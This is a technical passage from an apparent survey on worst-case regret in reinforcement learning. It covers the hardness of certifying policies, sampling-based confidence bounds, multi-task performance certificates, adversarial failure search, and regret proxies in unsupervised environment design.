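Certifying a set of policies stays hard under rectangular uncertainty even if there are no loops and every policy is deterministic. For a set, checking only the extreme probabilities can miss the worst-case regret. In a simple example, the agent lands in a left cell with probability $x$ and a right cell otherwise, and each cell has its own correct action. One prepared policy acts correctly only in the left cell and the other only in the right cell, so they succeed with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$. A policy that acts correctly in both cells always succeeds, so the better of the two prepared policies has a regret of $\min(x,1-x)$. This is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1, but 1/2 when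 $x=1/2$.

With more prepared policies and more uncertain transitions, each policy's value can represent a different polynomial. Finding transitions where every policy in the set falls short requires satisfying several polynomial inequalities at once, so certifying a set is as hard under rectangular uncertainty as under general uncertainty.

Finding a single policy seems harder than NP even in a simple case. Engelen and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when policies are deterministic and memoryless, uncertainty is rectangular and there are no loops. Informally, even someone who guessed the right policy would still have to check that no choice of transitions gives it too much regret, and that check is coNP-hard. The result doesn't carry over directly to randomised policies, because in the construction used for the proof, mixing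 actions can achieve lower regret than any deterministic policy.

### Hidden tasks and policies with memory

So far the policies have been memoryless, apart from the remark on 3-SAT. An agent that remembers what it has seen can rule out tasks as it goes. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) study how hard it is to find policies with memory when the list of tasks is finite. Parity objectives are a broad class of goals that includes reaching a given state and avoiding one.

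The simplest of their problems is absolute exclusion of hazards in every task. Their algorithm keeps track of which tasks are still possible. A task drops out when the agent sees a transition that has probability zero in that task. The algorithm works out which states are safe for every set of remaining tasks:

1. For a set with one task, it finds the states from which the agent can avoid hazards forever.
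2. For a larger set, it looks at transitions that are possible in some of the tasks but not in others. Seeing such a transition leaves a smaller set of tasks. The algorithm marks the transition as safe if the state it leads to is safe for that smaller set, and as unsafe otherwise.
3. It treats the remaining transitions as if anything that can happen in one of the tasks might happen. It removes every action that could lead to a hazard, an unsafe transition or a state with no actions left, and repeats this until nothing changes.

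The agent may then take any action that remains for its current state and set of possible tasks. In the grid world with the "look" action, both tasks are possible at the start, so the algorithm forbids stepping onto L or R. It permits "look" because looking leaves only one possible task, and the agent can then safely cross on the solid side.

The running time is proportional to $|S|^2\,|A|\,2^n$ for $n$ tasks, since there can be $2^n$ sets of remaining tasks. Ten tasks have about a thousand such sets, and 40 have about a trillion. For any fixed number of tasks, the time is polynomial in the number of states and actions. When the number of tasks can grow, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so some exponential growth is probably unavoidable.

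In practice, the algorithm may have to handle far fewer than $2^n$ sets, because it needs only those that can arise. If every informative observation identifies the task completely, only $n+1$ sets can arise, namely the full set and one for each task. Tasks that allow the same transitions with different non-zero probabilities also count as one task here, since no single observation can tell them apart with certainty.

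### Success that is almost certain

Probabilities matter again if a small chance of failure is acceptable. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with two card games. In the first, the agent has to name the card missing from a 52-card deck. It can look at a random card, reshuffle the deck and repeat as often as it likes. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, it succeeds with probability 1. In the second, the deck has one duplicate card, which the agent has to name. It can draw many times and name the card it has seen most often, but it can never be certain, because a different card might have come up most often by chance.

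An agent that knew its task would name the right card immediately, so when rewards are not discounted, regret in these games is the probability of failure. In the duplicate-card game, the agent can make its worst-case regret as small as it likes by waiting longer, but no policy brings it to zero, so no policy has the smallest worst-case regret.

Deciding whether the chance of failure can be made arbitrarily small in every task is also PSPACE-complete, and again takes polynomial time when the number of tasks is fixed. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm relies on situations in which the agent can safely gather evidence for as long as it needs. The agent can then act on its best guess with little risk that it has ruled out the true task.

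Finding the probability of success that a policy can guarantee may be much harder when that probability is below 1. Chatterjee and colleagues study an approximate version of this problem. Given a target probability $\alpha$ and a margin $\varepsilon$, the algorithm must answer "yes" if some policy succeeds with probability at least $\alpha$ in every task, and "no" if every policy falls below $\alpha-\varepsilon$ in some task. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable. Their algorithm may need a doubly exponential amount of memory, and a doubly exponential function such as $2^{2^n}$ already exceeds $10^{300}$ at $n=10$.

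This is an upper limit on the difficulty, so a better algorithm may exist. The cited lower limit comes from Raskin and Sankur, who proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two tasks without loops. So having few tasks helps when we want certainty or near-certainty, but it doesn't make the guaranteed probability easy to compute.

Still, hidden tasks are easier to handle than arbitrary hidden states. For POMDPs, the corresponding approximation problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance, however much time and memory it has. With hidden tasks, the agent is uncertain only about the task, which is set at the start and never changes.

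### What hardness says about ordinary problems

All these results concern the worst instances of a problem, so they don't show that a typical family of tasks is hard. KAPS solved most of its benchmarks exactly. The results also don't explain why a particular 36-state grid is difficult to solve, because they describe how computation grows with problem size, and any single grid has a fixed size.

Some of the hard instances also look artificial, because few designers would write such reward functions. Engelen and colleagues let the rewards in some constructions grow exponentially with path length to cancel the discount. At the discount they use ($\gamma=361/400$), the reward for a success after 100 steps has to be about 28,000.

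A family of tasks can be hard because of how the tasks conflict, even if each task is trivial on its own. The 3-SAT tasks have no loops, no random transitions and, without discounting, only rewards of 0 and 1. If each task skips the variables that its clause doesn't mention, every run ends within three moves, but finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard.

Some kinds of structure make the problem tractable. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, the linear programme described earlier finds the best randomised policy. Comparing two given policies is easy under rectangular uncertainty if they share no uncertain transitions, because the best case for one and the worst case for the other can then be chosen separately.

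Petrik and colleagues use a similar fact. If the transitions that the baseline policy uses are known exactly, its value is a constant, so the policy that improves on it most in the worst case is the one with the highest worst-case value. Finding that policy takes polynomial time for their rectangular uncertainty sets. They argue that treating these transitions as known is often a reasonable approximation, since an organisation's data usually come from running the baseline. This assumption helps less with ordinary regret, where the comparator is the best policy for each task and may use transitions that nobody has tried.

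When we cannot compute worst-case regret exactly, we can still bound it from above and below. Under rectangular uncertainty, we can quickly compute an upper bound by taking the best attainable value under the most favourable transitions and subtracting the policy's value under the least favourable ones. This bound can be far above the worst-case regret. For the policy that gives up at $c$, the bound is $1-0=1$, but the true worst-case regret is 0.072. Petrik and colleagues criticise comparisons of this kind because they can make a policy appear worse than itself.

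A lower bound is much easier to get, because the regret under any one choice of transitions provides one. In the same example, trying $x=1/2$ gives 0.071, which is almost the true maximum. It is therefore often easy to show that a policy has high regret, since one bad case is enough, but much harder to prove that no such case exists.

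## Estimating worst-case regret from samples

When nobody can compute worst-case regret, a designer can estimate it by drawing tasks at random, running the policy in each and recording the largest regret. This works for large simulators as well as small grids, because it doesn't require a formula for the transitions. However, the estimate may be far from the true maximum.

### Three sources of error

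| Source of error | Effect on the recorded maximum | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sample leaves out the worst tasks | Too low | More tasks, or knowledge of how regret varies between tasks |
| The policy's value comes from finitely many runs | Often too high | More runs per task |
| The best attainable value is unknown | Too low, if the best policy found so far stands in for the optimal one | An upper bound on the best value |

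Suppose first that we know every value exactly, so that only the missing tasks matter. The largest regret among the sampled tasks $M_1,\dots,M_n$ can't exceed the largest regret in the whole family:

$$\max_{i\le n}\,\mathrm{reg}(M_i,\pi)\;\le\;\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\,\mathrm{reg}(M,\pi)$$

For every policy, the worst-case regret over a sample of tasks is never above the worst-case regret over the whole family. Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, point out that the same therefore holds for the minimax regret, after optimising over policies. Rigter and colleagues represent uncertainty by a finite set of sampled MDPs and require only that the samples cover the possibilities adequately. If they don't, even an exact solution for the sample underestimates the regret over the family.

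The highest regret in a random sample of tasks can be far below the true worst case. If one task in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 250 tasks misses it with probability $0.9999^{250}\approx 97.5\%$. A 95% chance of drawing it at least once requires about 30,000 tasks.

Estimating regret from finitely many runs often makes the worst case look worse than it is. Suppose the best attainable success probability is 0.6 in every task and the policy succeeds half the time, so its regret is 0.1 everywhere. With 1,000 runs in each of 250 tasks, the largest estimated regret will typically be about 0.14, because it comes from the task where the policy was unluckiest.

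When the best possible value for a task is unknown, measuring regret against a substitute can make regret look too small. Corrado and colleagues, for example, use the highest return as a substitute in training. Suppose a policy succeeds at a task 72% of the time, a specialist trained for that task 80%, and the optimal policy 95%. The policy's regret is 0.08 when measured against the specialist, but its true regret is 0.23.

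### What a sample without failures shows

Say that a policy fails in a task if its regret there is above some limit, and suppose it fails in a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks. The probability that $n$ independent tasks include no failure is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If we see no failures, we can rule out every $\varepsilon$ for which this probability is below $\delta$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the failing share is therefore at most

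$$\varepsilon=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

| Tasks sampled, none failing | Largest failing share, at 99% confidence | Chance of missing a disaster that affects 1 task in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.8% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0046% | 0.005% |

The same formula applies if we set the limit at the largest regret in the sample. Engelen and colleagues estimated regret from 1,000 random environments. If those were independent draws that played no part in choosing the policies, we can say with 99% confidence that at most 0.46% of environments have higher regret than the largest they recorded. Regret in those environments could be much higher, because the formula bounds only how common they are.

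The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the tasks are. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) use this property for MDPs with random parameters in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*. The number of samples they need doesn't grow with the number of states or parameters, and several thousand were enough for tight bounds on their benchmarks.

The estimate depends on where the sampled tasks come from. If a level generator never produces a certain layout, no number of samples will reveal how the policy handles it. Assif and colleagues describe such gaps as "holes" in the distribution. As the sample grows, its largest regret approaches the essential supremum, which is the lowest level that regret exceeds with probability zero. This may be below the true maximum.

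The formula also assumes that the designer didn't use the sampled tasks to choose the policy. If they did, the guarantee is weaker. For a convex optimisation problem with $d$ free unknowns, Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, use an earlier result in which $\varepsilon$ solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

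With $d=1$ this is the formula above. If we use 250 sampled tasks to choose the best lottery over three fixed policies, the unknowns are two free probabilities and the regret bound, so $d=3$ and the failing share rises from 1.8% to 3.3%. The linear programme over occupancy measures has 41 free unknowns for an MDP with 10 states and 5 actions, and the failing share could be about 22%. Choosing a neural network's parameters is not a convex problem. The simplest remedy is to test the finished policy on fresh tasks, where the original formula holds.

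### When a sample can bound the maximum

If the family is finite, we can test every task. Working through a list takes fewer tests than drawing tasks at random. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, a list takes 1,000 tests, while it takes about 11,500 random draws to have a 99% chance of seeing every task.

If the family is infinite, we need to know something about the tasks between the ones we test. Suppose we can measure the distance between tasks, and regret changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Suppose also that every task in the family is within a distance $r$ of some tested task. The worst task then has a tested neighbour whose regret is lower by at most $Lr$, so

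$$\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\mathrm{reg}(M,\pi)\;\le\;\max_{i\le n}\mathrm{reg}(M_i,\pi)+Lr.$$

We can try this on the earlier example of a policy that gives up at cell $c$, with regret $x(1-x)/(4-x)$. The slope is never steeper than $1/3$. If we test $x=0,\,0.1,\,0.2,\dots,1$, every possible $x$ is within 0.05 of a tested one, and the largest regret we find is 0.0714. The true maximum is therefore at most $0.0714+0.05/3\approx0.088$. The actual maximum is 0.0718, so the bound is valid but somewhat loose.

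Random samples work too, as Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show for optimisation in general. For a fixed policy, we only need a sample near the worst task, rather than near every task. If a random task lands within $r$ of any given task with probability at least $g(r)$, the chance that none of the $n$ samples lands within $r$ of the worst task is at most $(1-g(r))^n$. So with confidence $1-\delta$, the bound above holds for the $r$ at which $g(r)=1-\delta^{1/n}$. In the example, $g(r)=r$ for uniform samples, since the worst task might be at an end of the range. With 250 samples and 99% confidence, $r$ is 0.018, which adds only 0.006 to the largest sampled regret.

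The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If there are $d$ parameters between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest difference in any parameter, then $g(r)=r^d$. Getting within 0.1 of the worst task with 99% confidence then takes 44 samples for one parameter and about 46 billion for ten.

Assif and colleagues give an example in which estimating the worst case from samples fails even though the function is very smooth. The loss is largest at the centre of a cube in which each parameter runs from −1 to 1. With 20 parameters, only about one uniform sample in a million has every parameter between −1/2 and 1/2. Without such a sample, the estimate is off by more than 1/4.

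The constant $L$ can also be large in an MDP. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of any set of next states differs by at most $\eta$ between two tasks. A policy's value can then change by up to $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Regret can change by twice as much, because the best value may rise while the policy's value falls. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is $180\eta$, but regret can never exceed 10, so this general bound is uninformative when $\eta$ is above about 0.056. Covering arguments therefore work best with short episodes or with specific knowledge of how the tasks vary.

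### A certificate for value on new tasks

The formula for the failing share assumes that we know in which tasks the policy fails. In practice, we have to judge this from a limited number of runs. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, account for both kinds of uncertainty. They consider value instead of regret, and their certificate states that the policy has a value of at least $B$ in at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of tasks. The method has four steps:

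1. Draw $n$ tasks independently and run the finished policy $m$ times in each.
2. Compute a lower bound on the policy's value in each task that is wrong with probability at most $\beta$.
3. Count the tasks whose lower bound is below $B$. Call this number $k$.
4. Solve an equation for $\varepsilon$, given the required confidence $1-\delta$.

For a success rate, the second step uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the lowest success probability that is still consistent with the results. Returns between $a$ and $b$ require a different bound. The simplest is Hoeffding's, which subtracts a margin from the average return $\hat V$ in the $m$ runs:

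$$\hat V-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}$$

Two other bounds make better use of the data. In the experiments, the DKW bound, which uses the whole distribution of returns, was often best with few runs, and the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance of returns, was often best with many.

The equation in the fourth step is easier to follow if we rearrange it:

$$\underbrace{\Pr\bigl[\mathrm{Bin}(n-k,\,1-\beta)<K\bigr]}_{\text{too few correct lower bounds}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}}_{\text{an unusually easy sample of tasks}}=\frac{\delta}{n+1}$$

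$\mathrm{Bin}(n-k,1-\beta)$ is the number of successes in $n-k$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1-\beta$, where a success means that the lower bound for a passing task is correct. If at least $K$ of these bounds are correct, at most $n-K$ of the sampled tasks can have a true value below $B$. The second term is the chance of at most $n-K$ failures when the failing share is $\varepsilon$. The designer may pick whichever $K$ gives the smallest $\varepsilon$ after seeing the results, because dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ accounts for this choice.

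Suppose all 250 tasks pass, with $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$. The best choice is $K=248$, which gives $\varepsilon\approx5.9\%$, compared with 1.8% if we knew the values exactly. With 50 tasks, the certificate covers at most about 80% of tasks, even if all 50 pass.

A simpler argument does better here. If we set $\beta$ to one in a million, all 250 lower bounds are correct with probability at least 0.99975. When they are all correct, no failing task can appear to pass, so we don't need $K$. Solving $(1-\varepsilon)^{250}+0.00025=0.01$ gives 1.8% again. However, each task needs a wider margin. With 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's margin grows from 6.8% to 8.3% of the range of returns, which seems worth accepting unless many tasks are close to the threshold.

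Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the certificate with an agent that must survive five steps to reach a goal. At each step it slips with probability $p$, which differs between tasks, and a slip ends the episode. The policy's value is therefore $(1-p)^5$. At $p=0.05$ this is 0.774, and if 774 of 1,000 runs succeed, the lower bound for $\beta=0.0001$ is about 0.72, so the task passes for $B=0.7$ but not for $B=0.75$. They drew 250 slip probabilities from a known distribution, with 1,000 runs for each, so they could compare the certified share with the true one. The certified share was slightly below the true share at every threshold, as it should be.

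They also tested the certificate on four benchmarks, using $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$:

- In a grid world with two slippery bridges, the certificate correctly showed that a policy using the less slippery bridge was more reliable.
- In two simulated robots, Cheetah and Walker, the tasks differed in the robot's mass and size.
- In a navigation problem called Zones, each task specified which coloured areas to reach and avoid, and in what order.

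In every environment, the certified share stayed below an estimate from ten million runs, and it came closest to that estimate where the policy was most reliable. Computing a certificate took under 0.02 seconds on average. On the two-bridge grid, the bounds were tighter than those from the earlier method in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), which models the uncertain transitions. The difference was larger on a bigger grid because the earlier method must divide its allowance for error among all the transitions.

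The certificate holds for a threshold chosen in advance. A designer who picks the most attractive threshold after seeing the results needs an additional correction. New tasks must also come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

### From value to regret

A lower bound on a policy's value doesn't give an upper bound on its regret, because regret also depends on the best value attainable in each task. In the five-step example, moving right is optimal for every slip probability, so the policy has no regret even in tasks where its value is low. In other tasks, a policy might have a value of 0.9 and still fall far short of that best value.

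To bound regret, we need an upper bound $U_i$ on the best value in each sampled task as well as a lower bound $L_i$ on the policy's value:

$$\mathrm{reg}(M_i,\pi)=V^*(M_i)-V(M_i,\pi)\;\le\;U_i-L_i$$

If the bounds $U_i$ and $L_i$ are each wrong with probability at most $\beta/2$, then $U_i-L_i$ bounds the regret with probability at least $1-\beta$. We can then apply the same theorem by counting the tasks in which $U_i-L_i$ exceeds a limit $D$. This certifies that regret is at most $D$ in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of tasks.

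If we know a task's transitions and rewards, we can compute its best value exactly. Otherwise, the easiest upper bound is the largest return the scale allows, such as 1 for a success probability. This bound can be very loose. With a slip probability of 0.1, the five-step policy succeeds 59% of the time, so we can't use this bound to show that its regret is below 0.41, although its true regret is 0.

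Running the policy more often doesn't give a better upper bound on regret, because the runs contain no information about actions the policy never takes. Two tasks might look identical along the policy's usual route while one of them has a large reward elsewhere. To improve the bound, somebody has to try the other actions or supply knowledge about them.

Suppose a task has a single decision between two actions. Action A succeeded in 700 of 1,000 trials and action B in 30 of 50. To bound the regret of always choosing A, we need upper bounds for both actions and a lower bound for A. With 99% confidence in all three, Hoeffding's margins are 0.053 for A and 0.239 for B. The best value could be as high as 0.839 and A's value as low as 0.647, so A's regret is at most 0.192. If B had instead succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, this bound would fall to 0.107. With only 50 trials of B, unlimited trials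 of A would reduce the bound to about 0.14.

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) extends this idea to tasks with many steps. Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the transitions and rewards from past data and calculates how wrong they could be. It then plans backwards from the end of the episode, assuming all the errors are in the agent's favour. This gives an upper bound on the best possible value and determines the policy for that episode. A second calculation assumes the errors go against the agent, which gives a lower bound on that policy's value. The difference between the two bounds is a certificate for the policy's regret.

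*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using such certificates to decide when a policy is ready, by collecting more data until the certificate falls below the required tolerance. This can take a lot of data. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes with a certificate above $\epsilon$ is at most about

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon},$$

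ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 6 million episodes for one task.

Another version shares data between tasks. It assumes that the agent sees a description of each task, such as a patient's background, and that the transitions and rewards depend linearly on that description. The certificate then holds for the next task even if an adversary chooses the description, so tasks don't have to be sampled at random. This guarantee is stronger than one that covers only a share of tasks, but it depends on the linear model being right. In a simulation with 10 states and 40 actions, the mix of tasks changed after 2 million episodes. The policy's regret and the certificate both rose sharply, and their correlation over the whole experiment was 0.94.

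### Rare hazards

The same reasoning applies to hazard states within a single task. If the policy enters one with probability $h$ per run, the chance of $m$ runs without an entry is $(1-h)^m$. This equals 5% when $h$ is about $3/m$. So after 1,000 runs without an entry, the 95% upper confidence bound on $h$ is about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that $h$ is below one in a million, we need about 3 million runs without an entry.

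Bounding the hazard probability in every task takes more data, because the bounds must all hold at once. With 250 tasks and 1,000 clean runs in each, we can be 95% confident that the hazard probability is at most 0.85% in every sampled task. Tasks outside the sample could have any hazard probability.

Runs in the same task aren't independent evidence about other tasks, so we can't pool the 250,000 runs to conclude that the average hazard probability is at most $3/250{,}000$, or 0.0012%. Suppose the policy always enters a hazard in one task out of 200 and never does in the rest. The average hazard probability is then 0.5%, about 400 times that bound, but a random sample of 250 tasks would include none of the hazardous ones 29% of the time. Schnitzer and colleagues note that standard bounds on the outcome of a single new episode require a fresh task for every run.

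When hazards carry a large penalty, estimating their probability separately is better than including the penalty in the returns. If the penalty is 100 and none of 1,000 runs enters a hazard, Hoeffding's margin for $\beta=0.0001$ is still at least 6.8 points with the penalty included. A separate estimate at the same confidence puts an upper bound of 0.92% on the hazard probability, so the penalty lowers the expected return by at most 0.92 points.

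Tests also have to stop at some point. A run that reaches its goal within 1,000 steps has succeeded, but a run that has avoided hazards for 1,000 steps might still enter one on the next step. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require that continuing a run can never lower its score. Under this requirement, a designer can't directly certify that a policy avoids hazards forever in a task without an end. The designer can still certify the hazard probability over a fixed number of steps, or discount later hazards and assume the worst about everything after the test.

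### Searching for bad tasks

Random testing mostly runs an agent on easy tasks. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead search for starting conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. We can treat each starting condition as a different task. A good agent provides few failures to learn from, so they train a predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. They then draw many starting conditions, test the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeat until it fails.

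They tried this on a simulated car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over.

| | Random testing | With the predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median episodes to find a crash (car) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Median episodes to find a fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate (car) | 11,000 | 750 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate (humanoid) | 510,000 | 15,000 |

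The last two rows show how many episodes it took to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability. Even a test of 300,000 random episodes, roughly as many as it took to train the humanoid agent, would have found no falls about 6.5% of the time. Random testing also made it hard to choose between agents. Of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 had no failures in a random test of 500,000 episodes. Using the predictor, Uesato and colleagues selected an agent that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

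A search that finds no failures doesn't show that none exist. The final agent may fail in ways that weaker agents did not, and the predictor would then direct the search to the wrong places. A simpler search, which retried every starting condition that had caused a failure in training, found no failures for one humanoid agent that sometimes fell.

Uesato and colleagues estimate the failure rate using importance sampling, testing risky starting conditions more often and giving each failure proportionally less weight. The estimate is correct on average as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected, but it can often be too low if the search rarely selects an important one.

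We can get a guarantee by making the search select every condition at least $1/w$ times as often as random testing would. The failure rate during the search is then at least $1/w$ of the rate under random testing. After $m$ episodes without a failure, the rate under random testing is at most about $3w/m$ at 95% confidence. If half of the episodes use random conditions and half use conditions chosen by the predictor, $w=2$ and the bound is $6/m$. This is twice the bound from random testing alone, but it is worth accepting if the predictor can find failures thousands of times faster.

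Searching for high regret is harder than searching for falls, since a single run doesn't show regret. But the search only has to find a task and a rival policy that does much better on it, without computing the exact best value. The gap between the two policies is a lower bound on worst-case regret. The designer should measure this gap again with fresh runs, because a search through many noisy estimates tends to select tasks where the policy was unlucky.

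## Training a policy for low worst-case regret

Searching for tasks where a policy does badly can produce training data as well as test results. Unsupervised environment design (UED) uses such a search to train a policy. A teacher proposes tasks on which the student, the policy in training, has high regret. The student trains on them, and the teacher then looks for new ones.

### The teacher and the student

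UED starts from a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze. Each combination of settings is one task. The simplest way to train is domain randomisation, which draws the settings at random and so trains the policy for high average value. UED replaces the random draws with the minimax regret game described earlier. The student picks the policy, and the teacher, as the adversary, picks the task.

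Dennis and colleagues proposed training a policy for low worst-case regret in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Nobody knows the best attainable value in a complicated simulator, so their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second student, called the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the first student's.

Teachers that learn to build tasks tend to keep building similar ones, which is why many later methods use a buffer of tasks instead. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates tasks at random, scores each by the student's regret on it, and keeps the highest-scoring tasks for training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the tasks in the buffer and keeps the edited versions with high regret scores.

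*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main guarantee from Dennis and colleagues. If the teacher and the student reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the student can solve every solvable task. The guarantee requires that no failure earns more reward than a success.

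The argument behind it also depends on two conditions. Without randomness, if successes are worth between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ and failures between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, failing at a solvable task gives a regret of at least $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$. A policy that succeeds at every solvable task has a regret of at most $S_{\max}-S_{\min}$ on those tasks and $F_{\max}-F_{\min}$ on the rest. If both of these spreads are smaller than $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$, and such a policy exists, then every minimax regret policy must also succeed at every solvable task.

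No such policy exists in the original grid world, so at equilibrium the student tosses a coin and falls half the time, even though both tasks are solvable.

### Why training may miss the equilibrium

Neural networks learn by small gradient steps, and these need not lead to an equilibrium even in a tiny game. In the same grid world, let the student go left with probability $p$ and let the teacher put the hole on the left with probability $q$. The expected regret is

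$$pq+(1-p)(1-q),$$

and the equilibrium is $p=q=1/2$. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the student moves $p$ by $-0.1(2q-1)$ and the teacher moves $q$ by $0.1(2p-1)$. The pair then circles the equilibrium, and its distance from it grows by about 2% per step. Starting from $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$, a distance of 0.1, the pair is about 0.27 away after 50 steps.

Larger problems add other obstacles. The teacher can only propose tasks that its generator produces, and a random generator may almost never produce the ones that matter. A teacher that learns to build tasks has to place every wall before it sees how the student does, so it gets little information about which choices made the task hard. The teacher and the student also rely on estimates of regret, which can be badly wrong.

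### Scores that stand in for regret

Training an antagonist for every comparison is expensive, so most methods score tasks with a regret proxy. The two standard ones use the student's own value estimate $\hat V(s)$, which predicts the return from each state. Let

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

be the amount by which step $t$ turned out better than predicted. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the good surprises over the $T$ steps of an episode and counts bad ones as zero:

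$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_t\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\Bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count. The maximum Monte Carlo score (MaxMC) compares the value estimates with the highest return $R_{\max}$ the student has ever achieved on the task:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_t\bigl(R_{\max}-\hat V(s_t)\bigr)$$

Both can rank tasks in the wrong order. The table treats each task as a single decision with a reward of 1 or 0 and assumes that the value estimates are accurate.

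| Task | Best value | Student's value | Regret | PVL | MaxMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze A: the student never finds the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze B: the student finds the goal half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lottery: a coin decides the reward, whatever the student does | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A teacher using either proxy would never choose maze A, where the student has the most to learn. It would choose the lottery as often as maze B, although no student can improve at the lottery. PVL misses maze A because the student never does better than expected there, and MaxMC misses it because the student has never achieved a good return there.

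Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues criticised the proxies on similar grounds in *No Regrets* (2024). According to Mead and colleagues, PVL and MaxMC usefully give low scores to unsolvable tasks, but in practice this leads them to favour tasks the student already solves most of the time. The alternative in *No Regrets*, sampling for learnability (SFL), replaces regret with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate. SFL trains on tasks where this value is high, so it favours tasks the student solves about half the time. In the table, it would also ignore maze A and treat maze B and the lottery alike.

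### When the worst task can't be improved

Even with a perfect measure of regret, training can stall while the student still has room to improve on some tasks. Suppose the family contains the two grid-world tasks with a hidden hole and also an ordinary maze. The student tosses a coin in the grid world, for a regret of 1/2, and has a regret of 0.4 in the maze. The teacher keeps proposing the grid world because regret is highest there, but the student can't do any better at it. The student never practises the maze, where it could reduce its regret to zero. Its worst-case regret is already as small as possible, so improving in the maze wouldn't make it better by the minimax criterion.

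Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. They call the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve on a mixture of tasks its irreducible regret. If a student is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret, then on a new mixture of tasks its average value is within

$$\varepsilon+(\text{minimax regret}-\text{irreducible regret of the new mixture})$$

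of the best possible. In the example, an agent that will only ever face the maze has a guarantee of $\varepsilon+0.5$, which is nearly worthless if returns lie between 0 and 1.

They point to a remedy from *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024). The student first minimises the largest regret. Among the policies that achieve this, it then minimises the largest regret over the remaining tasks, and so on. In the example, the student would keep its coin toss and go on to learn the maze.

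### Newer proxies

Mead and colleagues try to fix the preference for easy tasks. They observe that a task where the student keeps doing worse than expected is probably hard for it, although PVL ignores exactly those disappointments. Their proxy, maximised negative advantage (MNA), looks for the most promising point the student reached. In a deterministic task with exact value estimates, it rests on a valid lower bound:

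$$\mathrm{reg}(M,\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{n}\Bigl[\sum_{k<n}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^n V(s_n)\Bigr]-V(s_0)$$

The bound holds because another policy could repeat the student's first $n$ moves and then act as the student normally does from there. Suppose the student's value is 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.8 at a crossroads near the goal, with no discounting. If the student reaches the crossroads in one episode, the best policy has a value of at least 0.8 from the start, so the student's regret is at least 0.5, even if the student then fails in that episode.

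The full score averages these gaps over different starting points and lengths. Because the value estimates are learned, they may be too high in an unsolvable task, so any task the student has never solved gets a score of zero. Maze A in the table therefore still scores zero. The lottery still scores as high as maze B, because the lower bound fails when outcomes are random.

The experiments tested MNA on small grid mazes and on a version with a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the door, but in a few it blocks the way and the agent has to fetch a key. The test measured how often trained agents solved unseen, hand-designed mazes that always required the key. PLR did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, but with MNA it did better than every other existing method tested, including SFL.

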